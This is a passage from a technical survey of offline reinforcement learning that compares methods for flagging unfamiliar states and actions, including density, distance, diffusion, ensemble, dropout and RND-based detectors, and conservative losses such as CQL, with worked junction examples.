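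Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a broader objection to density thresholds. They would require an extremely precise model, and densities are hardest to estimate for out-of-distribution actions, which are the ones a detector has to recognise. Their method, SVR, needs the density only at recorded state-action pairs. It fits a normal distribution β to the recorded actions in each state (although *Beyond Penalization* describes the model as a VAE) and chooses a second distribution, u, that covers every possible action. For any quantity h(a),

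E_{a∼u}[h(a)] − E_{a∼β}[(u(a | s) / β(a | s)) · h(a)] = Σ u(a | s) · h(a)

where the sum on the right includes only actions outside the support of β. SVR sets h to the squared difference between an action's Q-value and the lowest possible Q-value, and adds the left-hand side to its training loss as a penalty.

Suppose u gives each direction a probability of 1/3 at the junction where 99% of the recorded drivers turn left, 1% turn right and none go straight on. The first expectation is then (h(left) + h(right) + h(straight))/3. In the second, the left turn contributes 0.99 × (1/3)/0.99 × h(left) = h(left)/3, and the right turn contributes 0.01 × (1/3)/0.01 × h(right) = h(right)/3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves h(straight)/3, so SVR penalizes only the unrecorded action, without scoring it or setting a threshold.

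However, this cancellation depends on an accurate β. If the model gives the right turn a probability of 2% instead of 1%, the turn's weight halves, and half of the penalty remains on a recorded action. If the model gives it 0.5%, the weight doubles and the penalty becomes negative, which pushes the Q-value up. Fitting a normal distribution to two distinct behaviours can easily produce errors of this size.

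### Distance to the recorded data

The distance to the nearest recorded neighbour, which can measure a dataset's coverage, also works as an OOD score and needs no density estimate:

d(s, a) = minᵢ ‖(s, a) − (sᵢ, aᵢ)‖

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, give a theoretical reason to use it. Under idealised assumptions about neural networks, they bound the difference between the Q-value at a new point x and the Q-value at the nearest recorded point x′:

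|Q(x) − Q(x′)| ≤ C · (√(m · d) + 2d)

Here d is the distance between the points, m is the smaller of their distances from the origin, and C is a constant. When m is 1, the bound is 0.12C for d = 0.01 and 3C for d = 1. In a small one-dimensional task, Q-networks were accurate between recorded points but much less accurate beyond them.

"When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function: Generalizing Offline Reinforcement Learning" concludes that many offline methods are too cautious about small gaps in the data. Three leading methods failed on AntMaze when the data from two small areas on the routes to the goal was removed, although recorded trajectories passed close by.

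*Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearest neighbours to pull the policy towards the data instead of setting a cut-off. For the policy's action π(s), it finds the recorded pair nearest to (s, π(s)) and penalises the distance between π(s) and the recorded action. A variant uses the average action ā of the k nearest pairs:

‖π(s) − ā‖

The variant improved results on almost no tasks and made training much less stable. The paper suggests that some of the k neighbours may contain poor actions. Averaging can also produce an action that is not in the dataset. If the policy proposes going straight on and the neighbours' actions are split equally between left and right turns, their average is straight on, so the penalty is zero.

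Searching a million records for every proposed action is slow. Li and colleagues' method, DOGE, instead trains a network g to predict distances. For each recorded pair (s, a), it draws random actions â from the whole action space and trains g to minimise

(‖a − â‖ − g(s, â))²

The optimal g(s, â) is the average distance from â to all the recorded actions in state s. DOGE sets a threshold G equal to the average of g over the dataset, and requires the average g of the policy's actions to be at most G.

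In the earlier example, a state has recorded steering angles of 0, 1, 2 and 20 degrees. These score 5.75, 5.25, 5.25 and 14.25, so their mean, G, is about 7.6. A proposal of 1.5 degrees scores 5.25 and passes. A proposal of 6 degrees also passes, with a score of 7.25, although the closest record is four degrees away. A proposal of 20 degrees fails, although the dataset contains it. DOGE does not apply the limit to each state separately, so a policy could still choose 20 degrees here if its scores in other states were low enough.

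DOGE's score also cannot separate two clusters of actions. If half the recorded angles are −30 degrees and half are 30, every angle between them has an average distance of 30, so going straight scores the same as either turn. This happens because the score is a convex function of the action, so it cannot rise to a peak between two recorded actions.

Li and colleagues see tolerating in-between actions as an advantage, because Q-networks interpolate well. This is reasonable if outcomes change smoothly from one action to the next. But the bound only limits how much the network's own output changes. At the junction with the locked door, going straight on has a true value of 0, but a network that interpolates smoothly between the turns' Q-values of 0.5 and 0.6 may give it about 0.55.

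### DOSER's diffusion detector

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data. They usually generate new examples by starting from pure noise and denoising it in many steps. DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, uses a single denoising step to test whether an action or state looks familiar.

It trains two diffusion models on the dataset before policy training starts. One learns which actions occur in each state, and the other learns which states occur at all. For a recorded action a, training picks a noise level σ, draws standard normal noise ε and forms

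ã = a + σε

A network Dₐ receives the noisy action ã, the noise level σ and the state s, and learns to return the original action a. The state model Dₛ learns to restore states in the same way, but receives only the noisy state and the noise level.

To score a new action or state, DOSER adds noise in the same way, denoises it once and measures how far the result is from the original:

Eₐ(s, a) = ‖a − Dₐ(ã, σ, s)‖

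Eₛ(s) = ‖s − Dₛ(s̃, σ)‖

After denoising, a recorded action should be close to its original value. The network has learned to move noisy inputs towards recorded actions, so it should also move an unfamiliar action towards them, which gives a large error Eₐ. DOSER flags an action if Eₐ exceeds a threshold τₐ, and a state if its error Eₛ exceeds τₛ.

#### A worked example

Suppose the recorded steering commands at a junction form two equal clusters centred on −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise level is 0.2, and the noise happens to add 0.1 to every action. One can calculate a perfect denoiser's output for data this simple.

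| Proposed action | After adding noise | After denoising | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83, an ordinary right turn | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 0.90, a sharper right turn | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.00, straight on | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For the recorded actions at this noise level, the 99th percentile of the error is 0.125, the 80th is 0.062 and the 60th is 0.041. With any of these as the threshold, going straight on is flagged and the ordinary turn is accepted. The sharper turn is accepted only at the 99th percentile.

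Unlike DOGE's score, the denoising error can be high between two clusters, depending on the noise level. At a level of 0.5, the noise pushes more than 5% of recorded right turns past the midpoint, and the denoiser then tends to restore them as left turns. These large errors raise the 99th percentile to about 1.5. Going straight produces an error of at most about 0.8, so a detector with that threshold would miss it. A threshold at the 80th percentile, about 0.15, would flag it for about nine noise draws in ten. Real actions usually have several dimensions, which can make clusters easier to tell apart.

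DOSER's noise levels (σ) range from 0.02 to 80, with a midpoint of about 0.5. Its networks include a direct path that carries part of the noisy input to the output, with a weight of 0.25/(σ² + 0.25). At the lowest noise level, this weight is 0.998, so the network returns almost any action nearly unchanged, like an autoencoder that copies its input. At the highest level, the noise hides the original action completely, and the best guess is the average of the two clusters. Going straight on then has an error of about 0 and the recorded turns have an error of about 0.8, so the error is lower for the action missing from the data, when it should be higher.

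DOSER draws a random noise level for each score, and *Beyond Penalization* argues that using several levels is more robust than relying on one. But a score based on a single draw varies by chance, so DOSER may flag an action one time and accept the same action another time.

#### Setting the thresholds

Both thresholds are percentiles of the errors on the training data, and each task uses the same percentile for actions and states. The percentile is the 99th for the random, medium and medium-replay datasets of all three running robots. For the expert and medium-expert datasets, it is the 80th for the half-cheetah and the hopper but the 99th for the walker. The two datasets for Adroit's pen task use the 60th and the 80th.

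A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of the training data, while one at the 60th flags 40%. A low threshold therefore flags many actions that the behaviour policy took. *Beyond Penalization* favours a low threshold for narrow datasets despite this, because a higher one might miss unfamiliar actions. For broad datasets, it favours a high threshold that leaves most recorded actions unflagged.

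How widely the data is spread does not fully explain these choices of percentile. A percentile already adapts to each dataset, since tightly clustered actions produce smaller errors and so a lower threshold. The walker's expert data should also be narrow, yet its threshold stays at the 99th percentile. *Beyond Penalization* compares percentiles on the half-cheetah datasets by how well the resulting policies perform. Without a simulator to test the policies, one would need another way to choose between flagging 1% and 40% of the data.

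### Likelihood or reconstruction error

The likelihood of an input is the density that a model assigns to it. *Beyond Penalization* prefers reconstruction error to likelihood because generative models, including VAEs and flow models, often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. A likelihood threshold can therefore accept unfamiliar inputs that it should flag.

Even a perfect density model can score an unfamiliar action above the recorded ones. Suppose the 24 action dimensions of D4RL's robot hand were independent and each followed a standard normal distribution. A typical action would lie about 4.9 units from the centre, and almost none would lie within 2 units. But the density is highest at the centre, about e¹² (roughly 160,000) times its value at a typical action. An action of all zeros would therefore have a higher density than any recorded action, although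 nothing like it appears in the data.

One remedy is a typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are unusually high or unusually low. Another compares the likelihoods from two different models. *Beyond Penalization* objects that both still rely on likelihood estimates. It argues that reconstruction error needs no density estimate and directly measures how well an input matches the patterns in the data. Computing this error takes only one pass through the network. A diffusion model can also represent several distinct behaviours without averaging them.

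However, denoising has the same problem in the 24-dimensional example. A perfect denoiser for that distribution pulls every noisy action towards the centre. At a noise level of 1, its error is about 2.4 for an action of all zeros and about 3.5 for a typical recorded action, so the all-zeros action again looks more familiar than the recorded one.

*Beyond Penalization* also measured how closely reconstruction error agrees with likelihood. It trained a diffusion model on a mixture of four normal distributions, for which the true density is known. Across 10,000 points, the correlation between reconstruction error and negative log-likelihood was 0.97. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, where the true density is unknown, the paper used a conditional VAE's estimate as the reference and found a correlation of 0.78.

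The first result shows that reconstruction error can closely track density when the model fits well, so it is not an arbitrary score. But the more closely the two agree, the more likely reconstruction error is to share the weaknesses of likelihood. A correlation of 0.78 leaves about 38% of the variance unexplained, and the disagreement could come from either model. The reference model is also the kind of VAE that *Beyond Penalization* describes as unreliable for data with several distinct behaviours, and the paper itself calls it only a rough approximation.

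The argument against VAEs is therefore stronger than the argument against likelihood in general, though the difference is one of degree. A VAE's code can distinguish a left turn from a right turn. SPOT performed better with a VAE than with a normal distribution on medium-expert data, which suggests that the code often makes such distinctions.

### The state that follows

An action that is common in the current state can still lead to an unfamiliar one, and a detector that scores only actions does not detect this. Entering unfamiliar states can cause uncontrolled behaviour at test time, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024). The detector's scores are also less reliable in these states, because a model of π_β(a | s) has to extrapolate when s is new.

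DOSER's state model partly addresses this problem. When DOSER flags an action during training, a separate dynamics model predicts the next state, and the state model checks whether that state is familiar. DOSER uses the result to decide whether to penalise the action. It does not check where unflagged actions lead, but this matters less during training, when every action starts from a recorded state.

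The check depends on an accurate prediction of the next state, but the dynamics model has the least data on the actions that DOSER flags. For example, if a robot has never gone straight on, the model may predict that it will roll into the corridor ahead when a locked door actually blocks the way. If other trajectories entered that corridor by another route, the state model will score the predicted state as familiar. In *Beyond Penalization*'s tests on halfcheetah-medium-replay, using the next-state check with a poorly trained dynamics model could produce a worse final policy than leaving the check out.

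## Flagging unfamiliar states and actions by model disagreement and novelty

Density models and autoencoders learn what the recorded data look like. Other detectors use networks trained to predict, usually, the next state or the Q-value, and measure how unreliable those predictions are. The most common approach is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ.

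### Lack of data and randomness

A prediction can be uncertain because data are scarce (epistemic uncertainty) or because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More data reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and only epistemic uncertainty marks a gap in coverage. If a robot's wheels slip on half of its passes over a waxed patch of floor, a model trained on a million recorded passes still can't predict whether they will slip on the next one. A detector that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty would flag the waxed patch, although the data cover it thoroughly.

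An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task and data, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Training moves all their predictions towards the recorded outcomes. Where there are no recorded outcomes, the predictions depend partly on the starting weights, so they tend to differ.

Suppose five networks predict how many centimetres the robot will move in the next step. Each outputs a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which estimates the randomness in the data.

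| Situation | Five predicted means | Each network's own SD | SD of the five means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at the junction, recorded 990 times | 29, 30, 30, 31, 30 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Waxed patch, recorded 990 times | 19, 20, 20, 21, 20 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Straight on at the junction, never recorded | 12, 31, 45, 22, 50 | 3 | 14.1 |

The networks' predictions agree for the left turn and differ for going straight on, which is the only real gap in the data. On the waxed patch, the networks all predict a random outcome, so the SDs they predict are highest there. The SD of 3 for going straight on is itself a guess, since the networks have no outcomes to fit for that action.

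One can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their means

The total variance is 9 + 198.8 = 207.8 for going straight on (an SD of 14.4) and 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 for the waxed patch (an SD of 10.0). The gap has the higher combined score, but a low threshold would still flag the patch.

### Ensembles of dynamics models

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ensemble to predict the next state and the reward. They then train a policy on short simulated trajectories that start from recorded states. The policy could learn to exploit the ensemble's mistakes, so MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward r̂:

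r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Σᵢ contains the SDs that network i predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This formula doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and based on disagreement. In the example above, the formula would penalise the waxed patch by 10λ and going straight on by only 3λ.

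Yu and colleagues intended the penalty to capture both kinds of uncertainty. The difference probably matters little for D4RL's running robots. Their simulators are deterministic, so a large predicted SD mostly shows that the network fits the data poorly.

MOPO's theory assumes a penalty term u(s, a) that never understates the model's error. The return in the penalised simulation is then never higher than the real return, and the learned policy π̂ satisfies

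J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε(π)

for every policy π, where J is the real return and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's simulated trajectories. MOPO should therefore do nearly as well as any good policy that stays where the model is accurate. If u measures the distance between the true and predicted distributions of next states, the theory sets λ to γ · r_max / (1 − γ), which is 99 for rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99. But a predicted SD does not guarantee a limit on the error, so Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

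The MOPO paper also tests other penalties. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the average return was 6,409 without a penalty, 6,406 with MOPO's penalty and 6,449 with one based on disagreement, though returns varied less between runs with the penalties. Using a penalty mattered much more when a simulated robot had to learn to jump from data on running. The return was −981 without a penalty, 4,017 with MOPO's penalty and 3,577 with disagreement. A penalty based on the model's true error, computed with the simulator, gave 3,819, so a more accurate error estimate did not improve on MOPO's penalty in this task.

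Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement directly. They train four networks and measure the largest difference between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

where fᵢ is the next state that network i predicts. In the example, this is 2 for the left turn, 2 for the waxed patch and 38 for going straight on, so a threshold of 10 flags only the gap.

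When the score exceeds the threshold, MOReL labels the state-action pair "unknown" and moves the simulated robot into an artificial state called HALT. The robot can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is −100. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertain steps but lets the robot continue. If reaching the dock gives a reward of 1 and a shortcut includes two uncertain steps with a penalty of 0.2 each, the shortcut still returns about 0.6, whereas MOReL would halt the robot at the first step above its threshold.

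Kidambi and colleagues bound what the best possible policy can lose to poor coverage. With unlimited data from the behaviour policy and perfect planning, the loss is at most

2R_max / (1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

where R_max is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters the unknown region. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 73 if that happens after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it happens after 500. A gap near the start of a task can therefore do much more harm than one near the end.

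MOReL's reported average score on 12 D4RL datasets for the running robots was 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. This does not show that disagreement is the better measure of unfamiliarity, because the algorithms differ in other ways and probably used different data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) notes that MOReL's results come from v2 of the datasets, which contains better-performing behaviour.

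### How closely the scores track model error

Lu and colleagues compared the scores under the same conditions. They trained ensembles on D4RL datasets for the half-cheetah and the hopper, then tested them on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot. For each transition, they compared each score with the squared error of the predicted next state.

In a harder test, they trained policies in the learned model without any penalty and kept those whose predicted returns were much higher than their real ones. They replayed each simulated state and action in the real simulator to find the true next state. This shows how well each score tracks the errors that a policy has learned to exploit. The table gives rank correlations between score and error, where 1 means that both put the cases in the same order.

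| Score | Half-cheetah: other datasets | Half-cheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: other datasets | Hopper: exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted SD (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined SD | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

MOPO's and MOReL's scores performed about equally well despite their different formulas, and the combined standard deviation performed slightly better than both. All three performed much worse on the half-cheetah when the policies were exploiting the model. A policy that seeks high predicted rewards can reach states where the model is wrong and the score is too low, so a test on ordinary unseen data may overstate how well the score protects training.

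Lu and colleagues tested the scores as detectors by checking whether they picked out the transitions with the largest model errors. For the worst 10% of transitions, the combined SD had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90. In other words, a randomly chosen transition from this group had a higher score than a randomly chosen transition outside it 90% of the time. For the worst 1%, the AUC was 0.93, but the average precision (the proportion of flags that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds) was only 0.25, so most flags for these rare errors would be false alarms.

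The scores were worse at finding the transitions farthest from the recorded data, and the combined SD's AUC fell to 0.79 for the farthest 10%. Lu and colleagues point to feature collapse, in which a network gives distant inputs nearly the same internal representation. They also see a possible advantage, because a model can still predict some distant transitions accurately, and training on these may help a policy generalise. Missing an unfamiliar state is therefore harmless if the model predicts it well, but it is a failure if the detector is meant to warn an operator that the robot is somewhere new.

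A score can also rank errors correctly without measuring their size. The combined variance is the square of the combined standard deviation, so both rank transitions in the same order. A threshold would flag the same transitions with either score, but a penalty also depends on how quickly the score rises. Lu and colleagues never got good hopper policies with the variance as the penalty, though it gave significant gains on the half-cheetah.

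The number of networks also affects the largest difference between two predictions, which MOReL uses to measure disagreement. If predictions follow a normal distribution, this difference averages 2.1 SDs for four networks and 2.7 for seven, so a threshold tuned for four networks would flag too many state-action pairs with seven. Lu and colleagues found that the combined SD changed much less with the number of networks.

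The best λ in their search ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 across 12 datasets. Retuning the score, λ, the number of networks and the length of the simulated trajectories raised the average performance of their version of MOPO from 34.2 to 65.2. The search appears to have used simulator results, which a truly offline method would not have. Using the same settings for all tasks, with λ adjusted automatically, still gave an average of 49.0.

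### Ensembles of Q-networks

Networks that estimate Q-values can also disagree, and using them requires no dynamics model. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, increase the number of Q-networks in SAC from two to N and use the smallest estimate as the target:

r + γ · minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

This formula leaves out SAC's bonus for random actions. The policy also learns to maximise the smallest estimate. The method, SAC-N, has no separate detector or threshold, but the minimum lowers the value of an action more when the networks disagree about it. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the smallest of N averages roughly

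m − c(N) · σ

where c is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500.

At the junction, suppose the networks' estimates average 0.6 for turning right (SD 0.05) and 0.9 for going straight on (SD 0.25). With two networks, the expected minimums are 0.57 for right and 0.75 for straight on, so the robot still heads for the locked door. With 10 networks they are 0.52 and 0.51, and with 50 they are 0.49 and 0.34, so in both cases it turns right. This may be why ordinary SAC's two networks are not enough offline. Each added network has less effect than the last, and going from 10 to 500 only doubles the penalty.

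An and colleagues checked that the networks disagree more about unfamiliar actions than about recorded ones. On halfcheetah-medium, the difference between the networks' average and smallest Q-values was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training. On hopper-medium, the normalised score rose from 0.8 with two networks to 100.3 with 500.

#### Why the hopper needed 500 networks

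Networks can agree about unfamiliar actions if they have learned similar slopes. Suppose four networks all value a recorded steering command at 0.6 and predict that the value rises by 1 for each unit further right. For a command 0.2 units to the right, they all return 0.8, so taking the minimum applies no penalty. If two of them instead predict that the value falls at the same rate, the estimates are 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and the minimum is 0.4.

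An and colleagues found that SAC-N performed worse when its networks' slopes pointed in similar directions. Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalises this similarity:

η / (N − 1) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨∇ₐQᵢ(s, a), ∇ₐQⱼ(s, a)⟩

Here ∇ₐQᵢ is the direction in which network i's Q-value rises fastest as the action changes, scaled to length 1. The product in angle brackets is 1 when two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. The sum covers every pair of networks, and η sets the strength of the penalty. EDAC calculates the term only at recorded actions, so it needs no examples of unfamiliar actions.

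The right amount of diversity depends on the data. With 50 networks on hopper-medium, the score was 7.3 without the diversity term and 101.6 with η = 1. But on hopper-random, adding the term lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7, and on hopper-medium-replay, η = 5 lowered it from 100.9 to 20.6.

Making the networks disagree more is not enough to flag unfamiliar actions. An and colleagues tried this on walker2d-expert by rewarding variance in the Q-values at recorded actions. With the reward at its highest setting, the standard deviation (SD) of the Q-values was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, so the penalty barely separated them. With EDAC, the SDs were 1.2 and 10.5.

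The table shows the number of Q-networks in their main experiments.

| Data | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker | 20, or 100 for expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |
| Adroit pen | 100 | 20 |
| Other Adroit tasks | 100 | 50 |

Some datasets need fewer Q-networks than the table lists, because An and colleagues mostly used similar numbers for all datasets from the same robot. SAC-N needed five or fewer on the replay datasets, which have wider coverage and so leave fewer gaps to penalise. Across 18 datasets for the running robots, SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning.

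Training time grows more slowly than the number of networks because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. On hopper-medium, 1,000 training steps took 21.4 seconds for ordinary SAC, 30.8 for EDAC with 50 networks and 44.1 for SAC-N with 500. At those speeds, a full run of three million steps takes about 18, 26 and 37 hours. Memory use was 1.3, 1.8 and 5.1 gigabytes. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the need for large ensembles as a drawback of SAC-N.

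#### Subtracting the deviation directly

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts a multiple of the disagreement instead of taking the minimum. "Bootstrapping" here is a statistical term for measuring uncertainty by fitting several models, and does not mean updating one estimate from another. The target becomes

r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β · U(s′, a′)]

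where U is the standard deviation of the ensemble's Q-values. In the junction example, setting β to 2 lowers the value of going straight on from 0.9 to 0.4 and that of turning right from 0.6 to 0.5. SAC-N's minimum with 10 networks is roughly equivalent to setting β to 1.6, but here one can change the strength of the penalty without adding networks.

The paper found that penalising only these targets did not control Q-values for unfamiliar actions well enough. The targets change what the networks learn about the recorded pair (s, a), but give them no training example for the unfamiliar action. The method therefore also samples unfamiliar actions and trains each network towards its current estimate minus a multiple of the disagreement, which lowers these Q-values as long as the networks disagree. Early in training, both the Q-values and the disagreement are inaccurate, so the size of the penalty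 must be tuned carefully.

### Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal units. If it is left on during prediction, running the same input several times gives different outputs, and their variance can serve as an uncertainty score. This gives something like an ensemble while training only one network.

*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies dropout to the Q-network and gives less weight to updates that rely on uncertain Q-values. As *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives the rule, the method divides each squared Bellman error by the variance of the next Q-value:

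(target − Q(s, a))² / Var[Q(s′, a′)]

With standard deviations of 0.25 for going straight and 0.05 for turning right, the variances are 0.0625 and 0.0025. An update that relies on going straight therefore gets one twenty-fifth of the weight of an update that relies on turning right.

The ensemble penalties lower an inflated target, while this weighting only reduces its influence on training. If every update for a recorded pair relies on the same overrated action, the network may still learn the wrong value, only more slowly. The weighting helps most when updates with reliable targets can outweigh the bad ones.

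The paper reports that dropout variance can identify OOD states, and gives ease of implementation as the reason for using dropout. It also acknowledges earlier criticism of the method. One problem is that the variance depends on how many units are switched off, so it need not shrink to zero as data accumulate. When An and colleagues re-ran the algorithm on their 18 datasets, it averaged 50.8, hardly better than behavioural cloning at 49.9. This is weak evidence against dropout as a detector, however, because the result also depends on how the algorithm uses the variance.

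### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and it converts each state-action pair into a list of numbers. The other trains on the dataset to reproduce those numbers. The score is the difference between their outputs:

b(s, a) = ‖f(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is the fixed network and f is the trained one. The difference should be small for recorded pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. Randomness in the environment does not affect the score, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. The waxed patch would therefore score low, even though the robot's next position there is unpredictable.

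The score fails if the trained network also reproduces the fixed network's output for unfamiliar pairs. Rezaeifar and colleagues tried RND as a penalty in offline learning and concluded that it did not separate OOD actions from recorded ones well enough. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) argue instead that RND could separate the actions, but the policy could not learn to reduce the score.

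Suppose the score is 0.1 near the recorded steering commands of −0.8 and 0.8, and exactly 5 everywhere else. A threshold of 1 separates familiar from unfamiliar commands perfectly. But when the score is used as a penalty, the policy learns by making small changes that reduce it. Around a command of 0, no small change does, so the penalty gives the policy no direction back to the data.

Nikulin and colleagues changed how the fixed network combines the state and the action. The simplest way is to join them into one long input. They instead used feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), where one of the two inputs sets a scale g and a shift b for each internal feature h that the network computes from the other:

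h → g · h + b

This strengthens the interaction between the state and the action, and it made the penalty easier for the policy to reduce. The resulting method, SAC-RND, scored close to EDAC on average on the running robots without using an ensemble. RND can therefore work as a penalty, but a high policy score does not measure how accurately RND would flag individual actions.

### Agreement far from the data

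Disagreement between networks can't reveal a mistake they all make, however many networks there are. In the table of predicted distances, the five networks disagreed about going straight on. But suppose the robot always moved about 30 centimetres per step in the recorded data, whichever way it turned. All five networks might then predict 30 centimetres for going straight on, because nothing in the data indicates that the door is locked. They would agree almost exactly, even though their prediction was completely wrong. The distance to the nearest recorded action could still flag the command as unfamiliar.

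The networks can also agree with each other and still be wrong about how random the environment is. If a small dataset happens to contain no wheel slips, for example, none of the networks would predict one. *Beyond Penalization* compares ensembles and dropout with its own diffusion score on a one-dimensional navigation task.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, replace disagreement with a classifier that learns to tell recorded transitions from those a dynamics model generated. They use it to estimate

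log [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)]

where p is the real dynamics and q is the learned model. Suppose recorded and generated transitions start equally often from the same state-action pair. If the classifier gives a generated transition a 20% chance of being real, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and its logarithm is about −1.4, which lowers the reward. This can catch an error that every network in an ensemble shares, provided that real outcomes exist for comparison. In a gap there are none, so the classifier has to extrapolate too.

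Another option is to combine a disagreement score with a model of the data. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, do this in MoReBRAC, a method from January 2026 that checks simulated transitions before adding them to the training data. A transition must pass three tests:

- A VAE must find that the state and action resemble the recorded data.
- Small changes to the input must not change the predicted next state too much.
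- Three predictions with different dropout selections must be close together.

MoReBRAC discards any transition that fails a test, and ends the simulated trajectory if the VAE's score is extremely bad. It also reduces the reward for accepted transitions near the edge of the data.

Removing the VAE lowered the average score from 76.9 to 29.6. Removing dropout lowered it to 72.6, and removing the test with small input changes lowered it to 75.3. This suggests that checking predictions for consistency cannot replace checking whether the input is familiar. But the comparison favours the VAE, because its score also controls how much rewards are reduced and when trajectories end early. The dropout test is also crude, because it estimates a standard deviation from only three predictions, and such an estimate typically has an error of about half its own size.

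MoReBRAC averaged 76.9 on 12 D4RL datasets, almost the same as SAC-RND's 77.2. Its clearest gain over ReBRAC, the method it builds on, was on hopper-random, where it scored 19.1 against ReBRAC's 8.1. However, Agand and Chen trained MoReBRAC's dynamics model and VAE on a pool of D4RL datasets that included expert data. The gain may therefore come partly from expert transitions that hopper-random does not contain, and the VAE may have accepted actions that were unfamiliar relative to hopper-random but common in the pool.

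## What training does with a flag, and methods that use none

Suppose a detector flags going straight at the junction, where the Q-network assigns 0.5 to turning left, 0.6 to turning right and 0.9 to going straight. The algorithm can forbid the flagged action, which leaves the policy with the two turns. BCQ comes close to this by choosing only among generated actions that resemble recorded ones. The algorithm can also lower the action's Q-value, but a deduction of 0.2 would leave it at 0.7, still above the right turn's 0.6. If the algorithm is training on simulated trajectories, it can end the trajectory at the flagged step, as MOReL and MoReBRAC do, so that later predictions don't build on a doubtful one. It can also train the policy to return to familiar states after leaving them.

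Several widely used offline methods have no detector, but their loss functions still favour some actions over others based on the data.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions that the network currently favours and raises those of recorded actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-network to minimise

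α · E[ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a_data) − target)²]

where a_data is a recorded action and the target is the usual Bellman target. The term ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the largest Q-value. Its pull on each action depends on that action's share of the sum, and the recorded actions pull the other way.

| Direction | Q-value | Share of the sum | Share of the data | Effect of the α term |
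|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 28% | 99% | Up, 0.71α |
| Right | 0.6 | 31% | 1% | Down, 0.30α |
| Straight on | 0.9 | 41% | 0% | Down, 0.41α |

The second half of the loss pulls recorded actions back towards their targets, but only in proportion to how often they appear. The right turn makes up 1% of the records, so this pull is weak, and CQL pushes its value down almost as hard as that of going straight on. CQL has no boundary between familiar and unfamiliar actions. It penalises an action to the extent that the Q-values give it more weight than the data do.

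Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's average Q-value in a state is very likely to be no higher than its true value. Individual Q-values can still be too high. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the underestimate grows with

Σₐ (π(a | s) − π_β(a | s))² / π_β(a | s)

This is 0.01 for a policy that always turns left and 99 for one that always turns right, although the data contain both turns. The same paper mixed random data into expert data for the walker and the half-cheetah, and CQL's scores fell as the random share rose. The formula suggests one reason, which is that each expert action becomes rarer in the mixture. Having a smaller share of expert data to learn from could also lower the scores by itself.

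### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add behavioural cloning to TD3 by changing a single line of code. The policy learns to maximise

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

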